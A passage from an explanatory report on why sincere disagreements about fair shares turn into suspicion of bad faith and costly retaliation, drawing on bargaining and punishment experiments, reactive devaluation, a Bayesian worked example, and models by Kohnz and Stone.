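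The researchers also asked people with no stake what division would be fair. They would have given the losers even more than the losers themselves thought fair. A winner might well have seen the loser's claim as opportunism, even though the loser's idea of a fair share was smaller than the neutral one.

Suspicion sometimes has a basis, however. In *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior?*, Buchan, Croson and Johnson (2004) asked participants in Japan and the United States what they considered a fair offer, then watched them bargain repeatedly over $10 or its equivalent. Participants' beliefs about fairness predicted their behavior when those beliefs matched their own interests. People who have seen others stand on principle mainly when it benefits them have some reason to be wary of the next person who does so. But doubting that someone will stick to a principle is different from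 thinking that they don't believe in it.

### Deadlock without suspicion

The researchers in these bargaining experiments did not ask participants why they thought the other side had made its demand. Thompson and Loewenstein write that each party perceives the other as acting unfairly, and that both honestly believe they are bargaining in good faith. But they measured what participants considered a fair wage, how long strikes lasted and what participants remembered. Their results are consistent with bargainers suspecting each other, but do not show that any of them did.

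The strikes have a simpler explanation, which Thompson and Loewenstein also emphasize: people dislike settling for less than they think is fair. A union negotiator could believe management was sincere and still refuse $10.46. *Fairness motivation in bargaining* (2013) presents a formal model in which people care about both money and fairness and do not necessarily find equal shares fair. Such people can come into conflict over principle, whatever they think of each other's honesty. In the lawsuit experiment, plaintiffs could also have a purely financial reason not to settle, because a plaintiff who expects the judge to award $50,000 has little reason to accept $30,000. This can't explain the wage strikes, because no judge was going to set the wage.

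Economists have traditionally offered another explanation for delay. As Babcock and Loewenstein describe it, bargainers don't know how little the other side would accept, so they hold out to show that they cannot be pushed further. If so, a party who suspects that the delay is tactical is right. But in Thompson and Loewenstein's second experiment, both sides could see what each salary and each day of striking was worth to the other, and almost every pair had a strike anyway. The bargainers may still have been unsure how stubborn the other person was.

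Researchers have studied motives in related situations. In the experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, buyers and sellers attributed each other's prices to greed, but they were trading an object, not dividing something they had earned together. A 1999 study of shoppers by Margaret Campbell, which Buchan and colleagues summarize, suggests that suspicion can also precede a judgment of unfairness. Shoppers inferred a motive for a price rise partly from the shop's reputation and the extra profit it stood to make, and that motive affected whether they thought the price fair. Someone who already distrusts a business partner might therefore judge the partner's proposed split less fair than the same split from a friend.

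An older study comes close to measuring how people judge an opponent's conduct. Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril (1954) showed students from Princeton and Dartmouth a film of a rough football game between their universities. Princeton students counted more than twice as many infractions by Dartmouth as by their own team. They rated Dartmouth's infractions flagrant about twice as often as mild, but rated their own team's mild about three times as often as flagrant. Calling a foul flagrant is closer to an accusation than calling a wage too high, though students could do so without judging what the player intended.

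### Why a concession may not reassure

An obvious way to dispel suspicion is to make a concession, but people tend to value an offer less because their opponent made it. Psychologists call this *reactive devaluation*. In a study by Constance Stillinger and colleagues, Americans judged an arms control proposal after hearing that either Mikhail Gorbachev or Ronald Reagan had put it forward. *Flawed Thinking* gives these figures:

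| Whom the proposal favoured | Told it was Gorbachev's | Told it was Reagan's |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union | 56% | 27% |
| The United States | 16% | 27% |
| Neither side, or both equally | 16% | 45% |

Research on reactive devaluation indicates that people rate a compromise lower after the other side has offered it than before, and rate concessions they have received below those the other side withheld.

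*Flawed Thinking* attributes the effect partly to suspicion. If I think my opponent has bad motives, I will assume that their concession either gives up nothing they value or hides a trap. This would make suspicion hard to dislodge, because I would treat a concession that ought to reduce it as further evidence of bad motives.

Other explanations don't require anyone to think ill of the opponent. Bazerman attributes the effect to the assumption that whatever is good for one side must be bad for the other. People can also sensibly judge an offer partly by who made it. Most Americans could not work out what an arms treaty would do, and Gorbachev was unlikely to propose one that hurt the Soviet Union. Stillinger and colleagues asked participants whom the proposal favoured, so the answers don't show what participants thought of Gorbachev's honesty.

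Money leaves less room for this kind of doubt. A union can calculate exactly what another ten cents an hour is worth, whoever offers it. But the union may still conclude that management could have paid the ten cents all along, and wonder how much more management is holding back.

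## How does suspicion turn disagreement into retaliation?

A's suspicion of B can start a fight over the 100 in two ways. If A thinks B is too biased to listen to reasons, A may stop arguing and apply pressure. If A thinks B is knowingly asking for more than is fair, A may be willing to lose money to punish B. Either way, B sees an attack and becomes more suspicious of A. Experiments support most of these steps, but researchers have usually studied them one at a time, and seldom in disputes where the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair.

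### The conflict spiral

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, proposed that disagreement leads to conflict partly because people see those who disagree with them as biased. They called the process a "bias-perception conflict spiral" and tested its steps separately.

Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes the researchers' first study, in which a university president explained her position on affirmative action. The more participants disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this had no significant effect. If the same holds for disputes about money, A can think B is biased for favoring a 50/50 split simply because A prefers a different split, even if A doesn't consider 50/50 extreme.

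Seeing an opponent as biased also affected how people chose to deal with them. People can respond to disagreement cooperatively, such as by listening and trying to understand each point, or competitively, such as by attacking the opponent's credibility. Kennedy and Pronin found that perceived bias mediated people's competitive responses to those who disagreed with them, meaning it statistically accounted for at least part of the link between disagreement and conflict. This finding alone would be weak evidence that perceived bias causes conflict, because someone who already wants a fight may call the opponent biased to justify it.

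Kennedy and Pronin varied how biased an opponent seemed. They asked participants how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on a policy issue they cared about. A psychological profile portrayed the senator either as prone to biased judgement or as fairly objective. Participants were more inclined to compete with the senator when the profile suggested bias, even though the senator opposed them in both cases. Nearly all still preferred cooperation overall.

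When an opponent used competitive rather than cooperative tactics, participants thought the opponent was more biased, had less hope of a peaceful resolution and were more inclined to respond aggressively. Someone who gets tough with an opponent because they think the opponent is biased therefore comes across as biased too, which makes the opponent more inclined to retaliate.

The dispute between A and B might escalate like this. A explains the 70/30 split, and B answers that partners share equally. A concludes that B's stake in the money has distorted B's judgement and that more explanation is pointless. A tells B to accept 30 by Friday or get nothing. B had been thinking of offering to take 45, but now wonders why someone with a good argument would need a threat. B decides that A only cares about the money, and warns a colleague not to work with A. When A hears about the warning, it confirms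 what A already thought about B. Each remembers their own attack as a response to the other's.

A's ultimatum is not yet retaliation, because A wants the 70 and thinks pressure is the only way to get it from someone who can't see reason. Psychology in Action explains the senator result in much the same way: people don't expect calm argument to move a biased opponent, so they think intimidation or an attack on the opponent's credibility is more likely to work. But B can't easily tell whether A's threat comes from frustration or from greed or spite, and may retaliate in either case.

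The spiral requires each side to see the other as biased, and in politics they often do. Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross, in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, found that supporters of both candidates thought their own side was more objective, to roughly the same degree. Expecting to be disliked may have a similar effect. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* cites research in which Democrats and Republicans severely overestimated how much the other party disliked and even dehumanized them. This mistake led them to dislike and dehumanize the other party in return.

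Pronin has applied the idea to much larger conflicts. In Princeton University's *Taking a deeper look at how people relate to each other*, she says that groups who see themselves as objective and their adversaries as biased may give up negotiation for "more aggressive unilateral approaches", and gives the Arab-Israeli conflict and Northern Ireland in the 1990s as examples. Those conflicts are very different from the experiment about a senator, in which participants described how they would behave and would have lost nothing by attacking the senator's credibility. A, by contrast, would have to give up 50 to deny B the same amount. The experiments also concerned perceived bias rather than bad faith, so they don't show how people treat an opponent they think is dishonest.

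### Do people punish the outcome or the intention?

Economists have studied costly punishment mostly with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders typically reject offers of less than a quarter of the total. They might be objecting to the unequal outcome or to the person who proposed it.

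Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, separated these explanations by having a random device make some of the offers. Responders were more willing to accept a low offer from the device than the same offer from another player. The money was the same either way, so at least part of their objection to a low offer must have concerned the person who made it.

People also judge an offer by what the proposer could have offered instead. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), the proposer could keep 8 points and offer 2, or choose one alternative, which differed from game to game. When the alternative was an even split of 5 points each, 44 per cent of responders rejected the offer of 2. Only 9 per cent rejected it when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10 points, which made the offer of 2 seem fairly generous.

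A could apply the same reasoning to B, but it works only if they agree about which option is fair. B could have asked for 30 and asked for 50 instead, which makes B look like a proposer who passes over an even split to keep 8 points. Players in the experiment had no obvious reason to think 8 and 2 fairer than 5 and 5, but B has a reason to think 50/50 fairer than 70/30, and so believes that asking for 50 was fair. If A assumes that B shares A's standard, A will wrongly conclude that B meant to be unfair.

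In *Testing theories of fairness* (2008), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher also tested intentions in a different game. They first pointed out two weaknesses in Blount's study. Participants who dealt with human proposers had to decide as both proposer and responder before they learned their role, while those who dealt with the random device decided only as responders. Putting themselves in the proposer's place could have changed the first group's answers. In one version, the experimenters also made up offers and attributed them to other participants, and the responders might have noticed the deception.

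Falk and colleagues gave two players 12 points each, with each point worth one Swiss franc. The first mover could take up to 6 points from the second mover or give up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. The second mover could then spend points to reward or sanction the first mover. Each point spent on a reward gave the first mover one point, and each point spent on a sanction took away 3.

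The first mover chose what to take or give in one condition, and a roll of dice determined it in the other. An experimenter rolled the dice at the second mover's desk so that nobody could suspect a human decision. The researchers also matched the odds to the choices people had made in an earlier experiment, because second movers might otherwise have resented odds that were harsher than a person's choices. The 112 participants were students in Zurich. Second movers stated in advance how they would respond to each possible move.

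| Response of second movers | First mover chose | Dice decided |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss imposed on the first mover for taking 6 points | 8.09 | 1.43 |
| Median loss imposed for taking 6 points | 9 | 0 |
| Sanctioned taking at least once | 55% | 22% |
| Never rewarded or sanctioned anything | 0% | 30% |

Some of the sanctions were as severe as the game allowed. After a first mover took 6 points, the first mover had 18 and the second mover had 6. About a quarter of second movers were prepared to give up all 6 to remove all 18, much as A would give up 50 by refusing it. Neither player would then have kept anything from the game.

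Second movers still imposed some sanctions when the dice decided, so people seem to object to unequal outcomes as well as to bad intentions. Falk and colleagues conclude that a theory of fairness has to include both. They also note that their experiment might exaggerate the role of intentions, because people may need to actually lose points to the dice before they get angry, and the second movers only imagined losing them.

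When the first mover was human, 40 per cent of second movers both rewarded gifts and sanctioned taking, 21 per cent only rewarded, 15 per cent only sanctioned, and the rest followed no clear pattern. A therefore could not infer much from B's past generosity about how B would respond to a perceived wrong.

These experiments compare someone who chooses an unfair outcome with a machine that can't choose. A has to decide whether a person who deliberately asks for 50 does so out of greed or conviction. Nobody in Zurich took points on the principle that the points were already theirs, so the results don't show how much more leniently people treat a sincere claimant than a greedy one.

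An excuse might soften retaliation. Falk and colleagues note that politicians and business leaders like to say that "there is no alternative", which makes it hard to accuse them of bad intentions. Similarly, B might get a milder response by saying that partnership law requires equal shares than by saying that B thinks they are fair. A could accept the legal reason without having to judge whether B is honest.

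### What happens when both sides can punish

In the games described so far, the person punished can't retaliate. Sugden and Wang (2020), in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*, point out that this is unusual, because people who impose losses on others commonly risk losses in return.

The chance to retaliate makes a big difference in *public-good games*, where each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a project that benefits them all. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, members contributed more when they could pay to punish each other. But Nikos Nikiforakis found in 2008 that when punished members could punish back, cooperators became less willing to punish and cooperation broke down. Sugden and Wang cite both results as a reason to doubt experiments in which only one side can punish.

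Retaliation is especially likely when people disagree about which rule applies. In *Normative Conflict and Feuds*, Nikiforakis, Charles Noussair and Tom Wilkening (2012) compared groups that had one obvious rule for how much to contribute with groups that had several plausible rules. When several rules were plausible, punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and so start a feud. The possibility of a feud kept people cooperating, but the cost of feuding cancelled out the gains from cooperation.

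Of the experiments on punishment, this is probably the closest to A and B's problem. Someone who punishes a low contributor may think they are enforcing a rule. If the low contributor was following a different but reasonable rule, the punishment looks to them like an unprovoked attack, and counter-punishment looks like self-defense. People could also retaliate without this misunderstanding, because a fine for following a reasonable rule is annoying even to someone who believes the punisher was honest.

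A related experiment shows how competing principles can lead people to reject offers. In *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, Fabian Winter, Heiko Rauhut and Dirk Helbing (2012) distinguish conflicts over which principle applies from conflicts over how far an agreed principle should restrain self-interest. In their ultimatum game, some players followed equality, some followed equity (shares in proportion to contribution), some were egoists, and some were "cherry pickers", who favoured whichever principle suited them.

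If A believes in equity and B believes in equality, A's best offer may be less than the minimum B will accept. Both can then end up with nothing, even though neither is an egoist. The cherry pickers make things worse for everyone else, because a sincere B makes the same demand as a cherry picker who did less of the work.

### Vendettas without a villain

Some people retaliate even when nobody has chosen the unfair outcome. Sugden and Wang studied this with a *Vendetta Game*, which they adapted from one by Friedel Bolle and colleagues.

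Pairs of participants first competed at a card game in which the higher card won. In the fair version, both players could replace their card up to three times. In the unfair version, one player could replace it three times and the other only once. The first to win four games received nine lottery tickets and the loser received three. One of the twelve tickets would win £24.

The players then took turns deciding whether to take tickets from each other, and neither could stop the other from taking. For every three tickets a player took, they kept one and the other two became worthless. If the loser took three tickets, the loser would have four and the winner would have six. The winner could then take three of those four, leaving the loser with one.

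After the fair card game, 44.2 per cent of pairs left the nine and three tickets alone. After the unfair game, when the player with the advantage had won, only 22.4 per cent did. The pairs destroyed about 31 per cent of their tickets on average after the fair game and 49 per cent after the unfair one. Both winners and losers ended up worse off when the rules had been unfair:

| Average tickets left | Fair rules | Unfair rules |
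|---|---|---|
| Winner, who started with 9 | 5.87 | 4.67 |
| Loser, who started with 3 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

Across the whole experiment, both players in 47.9 per cent of pairs ended up worse off than if they had left the tickets alone. They were also worse off than if they had stopped after the loser had taken three tickets, as two rational and selfish players would have done. In a third version, the player who encoded more words in six minutes won, and pairs left the tickets alone about as often as after the fair card game (38.9 per cent).

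The losers had little reason to think that the winners had cheated them. Participants had chosen their seats before the experiment began, without knowing that the seats determined who would get the advantage. Players were trying to beat each other under both sets of rules, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the difference. But a loser in the unfair game could see how many replacements the winner had used. Players with the advantage used it freely, and some losers may have blamed them for that.

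The winners also took more after the unfair game, although Sugden and Wang had expected them to be more tolerant of losers who took a few tickets back. The winners may have expected resentment and struck first, or an unfair game may put everybody in a worse mood.

The experiment did not test these or any other explanations. Sugden and Wang suspect that anger and resentment drove most of the taking, with perhaps some greed among the winners. In the experiment by Bolle and colleagues, players who reported more anger also took more. Vendettas were common there even when the players started as equals, and playing the game repeatedly reduced the taking only slightly. That counts against the idea that players kept taking because they had misjudged how the other player would respond.

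These results limit how much suspicion can explain. People can start a damaging fight because they resent a situation, and may target the other person only because no one else is available. Taking tickets also doesn't fit this report's definition of retaliation, because the taker gains a ticket each time and loses only if the other player takes some back. A loser who takes three tickets might want revenge, a fairer outcome or just more tickets.

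### When people say what they think the other person meant

The players' decisions in these games show whom they punished, but not what they believed the other player was thinking. Psychologists who study aggression in children have asked about this directly. In *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context* (2015), Kenneth Dodge and colleagues followed 1,299 children from twelve groups in nine countries for four years, starting at about age eight.

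The children heard ten stories in which another child did something to them for an unclear reason. They said whether they thought the other child had meant it, and what they would do. In every group, children were more likely to predict that they would respond aggressively when they saw hostile intent in a story than when they saw none. Because this compares each child's own answers across stories, the result cannot merely reflect a difference between aggressive and peaceful children.

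Children who saw hostile intent more often also had more problems with aggression, according to both the children and their mothers, even after the researchers controlled for earlier aggression. But the researchers didn't manipulate what the children believed, so something else about a story, such as how much the harm would have hurt, could have made a child both suspect hostility and want to hit back.

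### Which steps have researchers tested?

| Step | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement makes the other person seem biased | Kennedy and Pronin, on the university president | Correlation |
| Perceived bias makes people more competitive | Kennedy and Pronin, on the senator | Experiment, with imagined responses |
| Competitive behavior makes a person seem more biased | Kennedy and Pronin, on opponents' tactics | Experiment, with imagined responses |
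| A rival fairness view seems dishonest or greedy | None of the studies of punishment measured this | Missing |
| A deliberate unfair act provokes costly punishment | Falk and colleagues | Experiment with real money |
| Punishment provokes more retaliation when rules conflict | Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening | Experiment with real money |
| People who infer hostile intent are more aggressive | Dodge and colleagues | Correlation, in children |

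None of these studies follows a dispute over fair shares from sincere disagreement, through suspicion of bad faith, to retaliation. Thompson and Loewenstein's wage bargaining experiments cover the disagreement about fairness and a costly strike, but not the suspicion in between.

The missing step matters because people may respond differently to bias than to bad faith. Kennedy and Pronin's participants became more competitive when they thought a senator was biased. They might have become far more competitive if they had thought the senator was a liar. Or people may treat the two alike, since both give them a reason to stop listening. The punishment experiments can't show which is true without measuring what each side believes about the other's sincerity.

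### Can a different explanation prevent the fight?

If suspicion helps cause the fight, people should fight less when they have a more charitable explanation for what the other side wants. The senator experiment is some evidence for this. Participants were more willing to cooperate with an opponent after reading a profile describing the opponent as objective. In real disputes, though, people rarely have such a profile, and B can't convince A just by claiming to be objective.

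In *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts* (2014), Meytal Nasie and colleagues taught people about naive realism in separate studies of Jewish Israelis and Palestinian citizens of Israel. In both groups, participants with hawkish views became more open to the other side's account of the history of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. This is encouraging because hawks might seem the hardest people to persuade. But the researchers did not test whether this openness made anyone less likely to retaliate.

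Nasie and colleagues expected the lesson to work by helping people recognize the bias in themselves. This may explain why lessons about the self-serving bias did not help the negotiators in the previous section, who seemed to apply them only to their opponents. If A learns about naive realism and applies it only to B, A gains a term for B's bias without recognizing the same bias in A's own judgment.

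Views about fairness may also be harder to change than other judgements. Stark and Milyavsky tried to reduce bias in students' predictions of what a judge would decide and in their assessments of what was fair. The intervention improved the predictions, even among students with a strong desire for definite answers, but the fairness assessments remained biased. No future event will show A that 50/50 was fair in the way that a judge's decision can prove a prediction wrong.

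People can also fight less without thinking any better of each other. In *The Psychology of Negative Sum Competition in Strategic Interactions*, participants were less likely to compete in ways that harmed both sides when they were advised to consider the later consequences of their actions. They also competed less when they took discrete turns instead of acting in continuous time, which gave them more time to think. A could follow the same advice and still believe that B is a cheat. If A refused the 50/50 split, A would lose 50, and B might spend years retaliating.

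## When is it a mistake to infer bad faith from a fairness claim?

A fairness claim is evidence of bad faith only if dishonest people are more likely to make it than honest people. Someone who underestimates how many honest people would make the same claim will therefore see bad faith too often. But suspicion is sometimes right, because some people do use fairness claims to disguise greed.

### Bayes' rule with 100 partners

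Bayes' rule is a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose A imagines 100 people who might be in B's place and thinks that 20 are exploiters, who call a demand fair without believing it, and the other 80 are sincere. Before B asks for anything, then, A puts the probability that B is an exploiter at 0.2.

B then asks for 50. Suppose half of the 20 exploiters and half of the 80 sincere people would do the same. Of those 50 people, 10 are exploiters, so the probability that B is one is still 0.2, and A has learned nothing about B's honesty from the request.

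Now suppose A believes that only 5 per cent of sincere people would ask for 50. That is 4 people instead of 40. Exploiters now make up 10 of the 14 people who ask, and the probability rises to about 0.71. As a formula, with *q* for the share of sincere people who would ask for 50:

probability that B is an exploiter = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × *q*)

| Share of sincere people who A thinks would ask for 50 | Probability that B is an exploiter |
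|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 12.5% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.93 |

In every row, A reasons correctly and starts with the same fairly good opinion of B. The rows differ only in how likely A thinks a sincere person is to ask for 50. Naive realism leads A toward the assumptions at the bottom of the table, because if A believes any reasonable person can see that 70/30 is fair, A will also believe that hardly anyone could sincerely ask for 50.

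### How rare is sincere disagreement?

Nobody has measured how many sincere people in B's position would ask for 50, but experiments with bystanders give some idea. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, two people did a job, one of them received all six dollars, and a third person decided whether to redistribute the money. The third person had no share in it, so greed can't explain the decision.

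The most common view in Western countries was the meritocratic one, that inequality is acceptable if it comes from merit but not if it comes from luck. But in many countries there was also substantial support for accepting both kinds of inequality and for accepting neither. IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief on redistribution, puts 25.6 per cent of respondents in an egalitarian group that wants to redistribute final outcomes. If 25.6 per cent of sincere people would ask for 50, the probability that B is an exploiter is 0.33, well below 0.71.

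That comparison probably makes B's position look more popular than it is. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair, and AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that people were on average more willing to accept inequality based on work. Since A did more of the work and wasn't just luckier, fewer bystanders might favour 50/50 than the share of egalitarians suggests.

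People can ask for equal shares without being egalitarians. In *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, impartial spectators divided earnings between two workers, knowing only how likely it was that performance had determined who earned what. Most of the meritocrats became much more inclined to equalize the earnings as this became less certain. So if A and B had kept poor records of who did what, B might ask for 50 while agreeing with A that pay should follow work. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that meritocrats who neglect the available evidence about who earned what can also act like egalitarians. But people can disagree about fairness even when they have complete information. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden gave Americans and Norwegians identical decisions and told them exactly where the inequality came from, and the two groups' fairness views still differed significantly.

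B also has a stake in the outcome, and people tend to favour the principle that benefits them. This makes B's claim a worse guide to what is fair, but also weaker evidence that B is lying. Suppose that 10 of the 80 sincere people would call 50/50 fair even if they had nothing to gain, and that another 30 would come to believe it because they had done less of the work. If A polls neutral friends, A will find that only one in eight supports 50/50 and will put the probability that B is an exploiter at 0.5. But half of the sincere people in B's position would ask for 50, so the correct probability is 0.2.

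### From a probability to a punishment

A's estimate of the probability that B is an exploiter may change gradually, but A has to either accept 50 or refuse it, which costs A 50. Suppose A values punishing an exploiter at 100, counting both satisfaction and deterrence, and punishing a sincere person at nothing. A will then refuse if the estimated probability is above 0.5.

With that threshold, a tiny misjudgement can decide the outcome. If A thinks 13 per cent of sincere people would ask for 50, the probability of bad faith is 0.49 and A accepts. If A thinks 12 per cent would, the probability is 0.51, so A refuses and both get nothing. If A had scruples about punishing a sincere partner and counted it as a further loss of 50, the threshold would rise to two thirds, which is still below 0.71.

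Suppose A refuses, and B angrily says they will never work together again. Perhaps 80 per cent of exploiters would react like this, and so would 80 per cent of sincere people who had just lost 50 for making an honest claim. In that case, B's anger should not change A's estimate of the probability that B is an exploiter. But A still thinks the claim was unreasonable, so A may expect a sincere person to see the point and apologize, and assume that only 20 per cent would get angry. B's anger then raises A's estimate from 0.71 to 0.91. A has provoked the reaction and then treated it as independent confirmation. B can make the same mistake about A's refusal, which is how the conflict spiral in the previous section could arise between two people who both reason carefully from wrong assumptions.

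A can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Someone who sincerely believes in equal shares would ask for them on the next project too. If B does so and A treats the second request as new evidence, as strong as the first, A's estimate of bad faith rises from 0.71 to 0.96.

### A deal that fails without suspicion

Misjudging the other side's view of fairness can ruin a deal even if neither side suspects the other of bad faith. This is the main result of Kohnz's model of the ultimatum game. In this version, both players know in advance what fallback payment each will get if the responder rejects the offer.

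The fallbacks allow different views of what is fair. Suppose the total is 100, the responder's fallback is 20 and the proposer's is nothing. One view is that each should get 50. Another is that the responder should first get 20 and the two should split the remaining 80, which gives the proposer 40 and the responder 60. Kohnz represents these views with a number, γ, which sets how much the difference between the players' shares should reflect the difference between their fallbacks. γ is 0 for equal shares and 1 for splitting what remains after the fallbacks.

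Kohnz assumes that people want money but dislike departures from what they consider fair, and that they mind getting too little at least as much as getting too much. A *sophisticated* proposer knows the responder's view of fairness, while a *naive* proposer assumes that the responder shares the proposer's view.

Suppose the proposer believes in 50/50 and the responder in 40/60. Suppose also that every unit by which the gap between their payments departs from the fair gap costs the responder half a unit of satisfaction, in either direction. The result then follows in four steps:

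1. The responder is satisfied with the fallback payments as far as fairness goes, because they leave the responder 20 ahead, the same gap as in a 40/60 split. Refusing is therefore worth 20.
2. The lowest offer the responder will accept is 40. It leaves the responder 20 behind instead of 20 ahead, a departure of 40, which costs 20 in satisfaction and leaves 20.
3. A sophisticated proposer works this out, offers 40 and keeps 60.
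4. A naive proposer thinks the responder also believes in equal shares, and calculates that such a responder would accept 30. The proposer offers 30, the responder refuses, and they get nothing and 20.

Failing to reach a deal is especially wasteful because the proposer would have given away much more than 40 to avoid it. If the proposer minds falling short as much as the responder does, the proposer would give away up to 80 rather than have no deal.

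Kohnz proves that sophisticated proposers always get a deal if they also know how much the responder minds unfairness, so bias alone is not enough to cause a breakdown in this model. Naivety isn't always enough either, because a naive proposer who strongly dislikes getting too much would offer 50 in this example, and the responder would accept. If proposers don't know how much responders mind unfairness, sophisticated ones sometimes fail to reach a deal too, but naive ones fail at least as often.

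To be sophisticated in this sense, a proposer has to know what this particular responder thinks is fair, which takes far more than knowing that people are biased. That may help explain why teaching negotiators about self-serving bias did not help them in the experiments by Babcock and colleagues.

Some evidence fits the model. Kohnz cites an experiment by Marc Knez and Colin Camerer in which players with unequal fallbacks rejected 45 to 48 per cent of offers, compared with roughly 20 per cent in ordinary ultimatum games. This doesn't show that naivety was the cause, since having any fallback could make people more willing to refuse.

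The model also leaves out what the proposer thinks after a refusal. A naive proposer would struggle to find an innocent explanation, since anyone who shared the proposer's standard would have accepted. Researchers can face the same problem. In a 2001 experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, responders had a fallback of 10 and proposers had none. When proposers kept 8 and offered 12, 24 per cent of responders refused, although refusing cost them 2. Only 4 per cent refused when the proposer kept 5 and offered 15. The researchers took this as evidence of spite, because both offers gave the responder more than the proposer. Kohnz points out that a responder might sincerely think it fair to take the fallback of 10 and split the other 10 equally, which would give the proposer 5 and the responder 15. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

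### Why misjudged motives can get worse

Kohnz's bargainers meet only once, but the economist Daniel Stone (2016), in *Bias and Affective Polarization*, modelled two people who deal with each other repeatedly and judge each other's character as they go. Stone wrote mainly about American political parties but suggests the model could also apply to spouses or business partners. In the Mercatus Center interview *Polarization and Behavioral Economics*, Stone gives an example of mistaken dislike: if I like people who give to charity and underestimate how much you give, I will dislike you too much.

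In the model, each player repeatedly chooses an action, which for A and B could be how much to demand. Players demand more if they are selfish, if they sincerely believe a higher figure is right, or if they believe the other player is selfish, because people are less generous to those they think selfish. Each player sees the other's demand, subtracts the parts that seem to come from sincere belief and from a reaction to perceived selfishness, and attributes the rest to the other's selfishness.

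Suppose the players' sincere views differ by 10 units more than either realizes. This mistake is an example of *false consensus bias*, the tendency to think others are more like oneself than they are. In the first round, each sees a demand that is 10 higher than expected and attributes the extra 10 to selfishness. In the second round, each responds by asking for 10 more. Neither knows that the other has misjudged them, so neither recognizes the tougher demand as a response. Each now sees 20 unexplained units, averages this with the 10 from the first round, and overestimates the other's selfishness by 15.

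If the players give their initial opinions almost no weight and respond to selfishness in full, the overestimates in the first four rounds are about 10, 15, 18 and 21. The increases keep shrinking, but the overestimate has no upper limit. *Just a Big Misunderstanding?* (Stone, 2020), which contains the published version of the model, concludes that dislike can become arbitrarily large even between two people who are hardly selfish, though this requires fairly extreme conditions. In one of the 2016 paper's simulations, the players' estimates of each other's selfishness roughly quadrupled over 1,000 rounds.

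Stone also studied players who understand each other's sincere views but start with too low an opinion of each other's character. This mistake never grows and usually shrinks, because someone who expects selfish behaviour isn't surprised to see it and may see better behaviour than expected. In one of Stone's examples, an initial overestimate of 1 fell to 0.75 after one round and 0.5 after two. This suggests that A would do less lasting damage by starting with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2 than by believing that hardly any sincere person would ask for 50. Experience can correct a bad first impression, but more evidence may not help if A misinterprets it.

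People can also seem greedier than they are because they expect to haggle. Stone gives the example of a party that wants 75 per cent of something but asks for 90 because it expects the other side to push back. If the other side overlooks this, it will think the party wants more than it does. If B called such an inflated figure fair, A would be right to doubt this strategic claim but could still overestimate how much B wants.

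These results depend on players never discovering their mistake. The players don't explain themselves to each other or worry about their reputations, and Stone acknowledges that real disagreements often don't escalate. Selfishness in the model means putting private gain ahead of the common good, which someone can do without lying.

### How often is suspicion right?

A could object that the example underestimates how many exploiters would ask for 50, since an exploiter who did only 30 per cent of the work has an obvious reason to appeal to equality. If all 20 exploiters would ask for 50, rather than just 10 of them, the probability that B is an exploiter rises to a third, even if half of sincere people would ask for 50 too. If only a quarter of sincere people would, it rises to a half. If A is right that only 5 per cent would, it is 0.83, and a more trusting person would be mistaken.

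International climate negotiations offer some support for suspicion. In *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2007) estimated what different rules for sharing the burden of emissions cuts would cost each party, and surveyed 230 people involved in climate policy about which rules the parties favoured. The rules included equal emissions per person, equal percentage cuts, and payment in proportion to pollution or to national income. Respondents' ranking of how strongly Russia favoured each rule exactly matched the order of the rules' costs to Russia, and the match for the European Union was also close.

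There were exceptions. About half of the respondents thought the EU strongly supported exempting poor countries, which would have raised the EU's costs. More importantly, the survey measured which rules people *thought* each party favoured. If respondents assumed countries follow their interests, their answers would match the costs whether or not the countries did.

The survey also asked whether material self-interest played an important role in each party's choice of its main rule:

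| Respondents | Said yes about the EU | Said yes about developing countries and China |
|---|---|---|
| From the EU | 51.9% | 96.8% |
| From developing countries and China | 70.8% | 75.3% |

Both groups saw more self-interest in the other side than the other side saw in itself. But even among respondents from developing countries and China, three quarters thought self-interest mattered to their own side's position. Suspecting self-interest was therefore not unusual, though respondents were more reluctant to see it in their own side. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009), a later version of the study, also found that people attributed better motives to regions that backed the rule they themselves preferred.

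### Exempting oneself

One person in a dispute may be roughly right about the other and still wrong to treat them as a special case. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) describes a study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or gain by betraying the other. Participants thought that 64 per cent of their peers would cooperate, and 61 per cent did. But 84 per cent said they would cooperate themselves. They judged other people accurately but failed to apply the same judgement to themselves.

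In Kruger and Gilovich's experiment on dividing responsibility, which is closer to a dispute over shares, participants overestimated how self-serving their partners would be. But even if A is entirely right to be cynical about B, the same reasoning applies to A, who gains as much from a 70/30 split instead of 50/50 as B gains from 50/50 instead of 70/30, which is 20 in each case.

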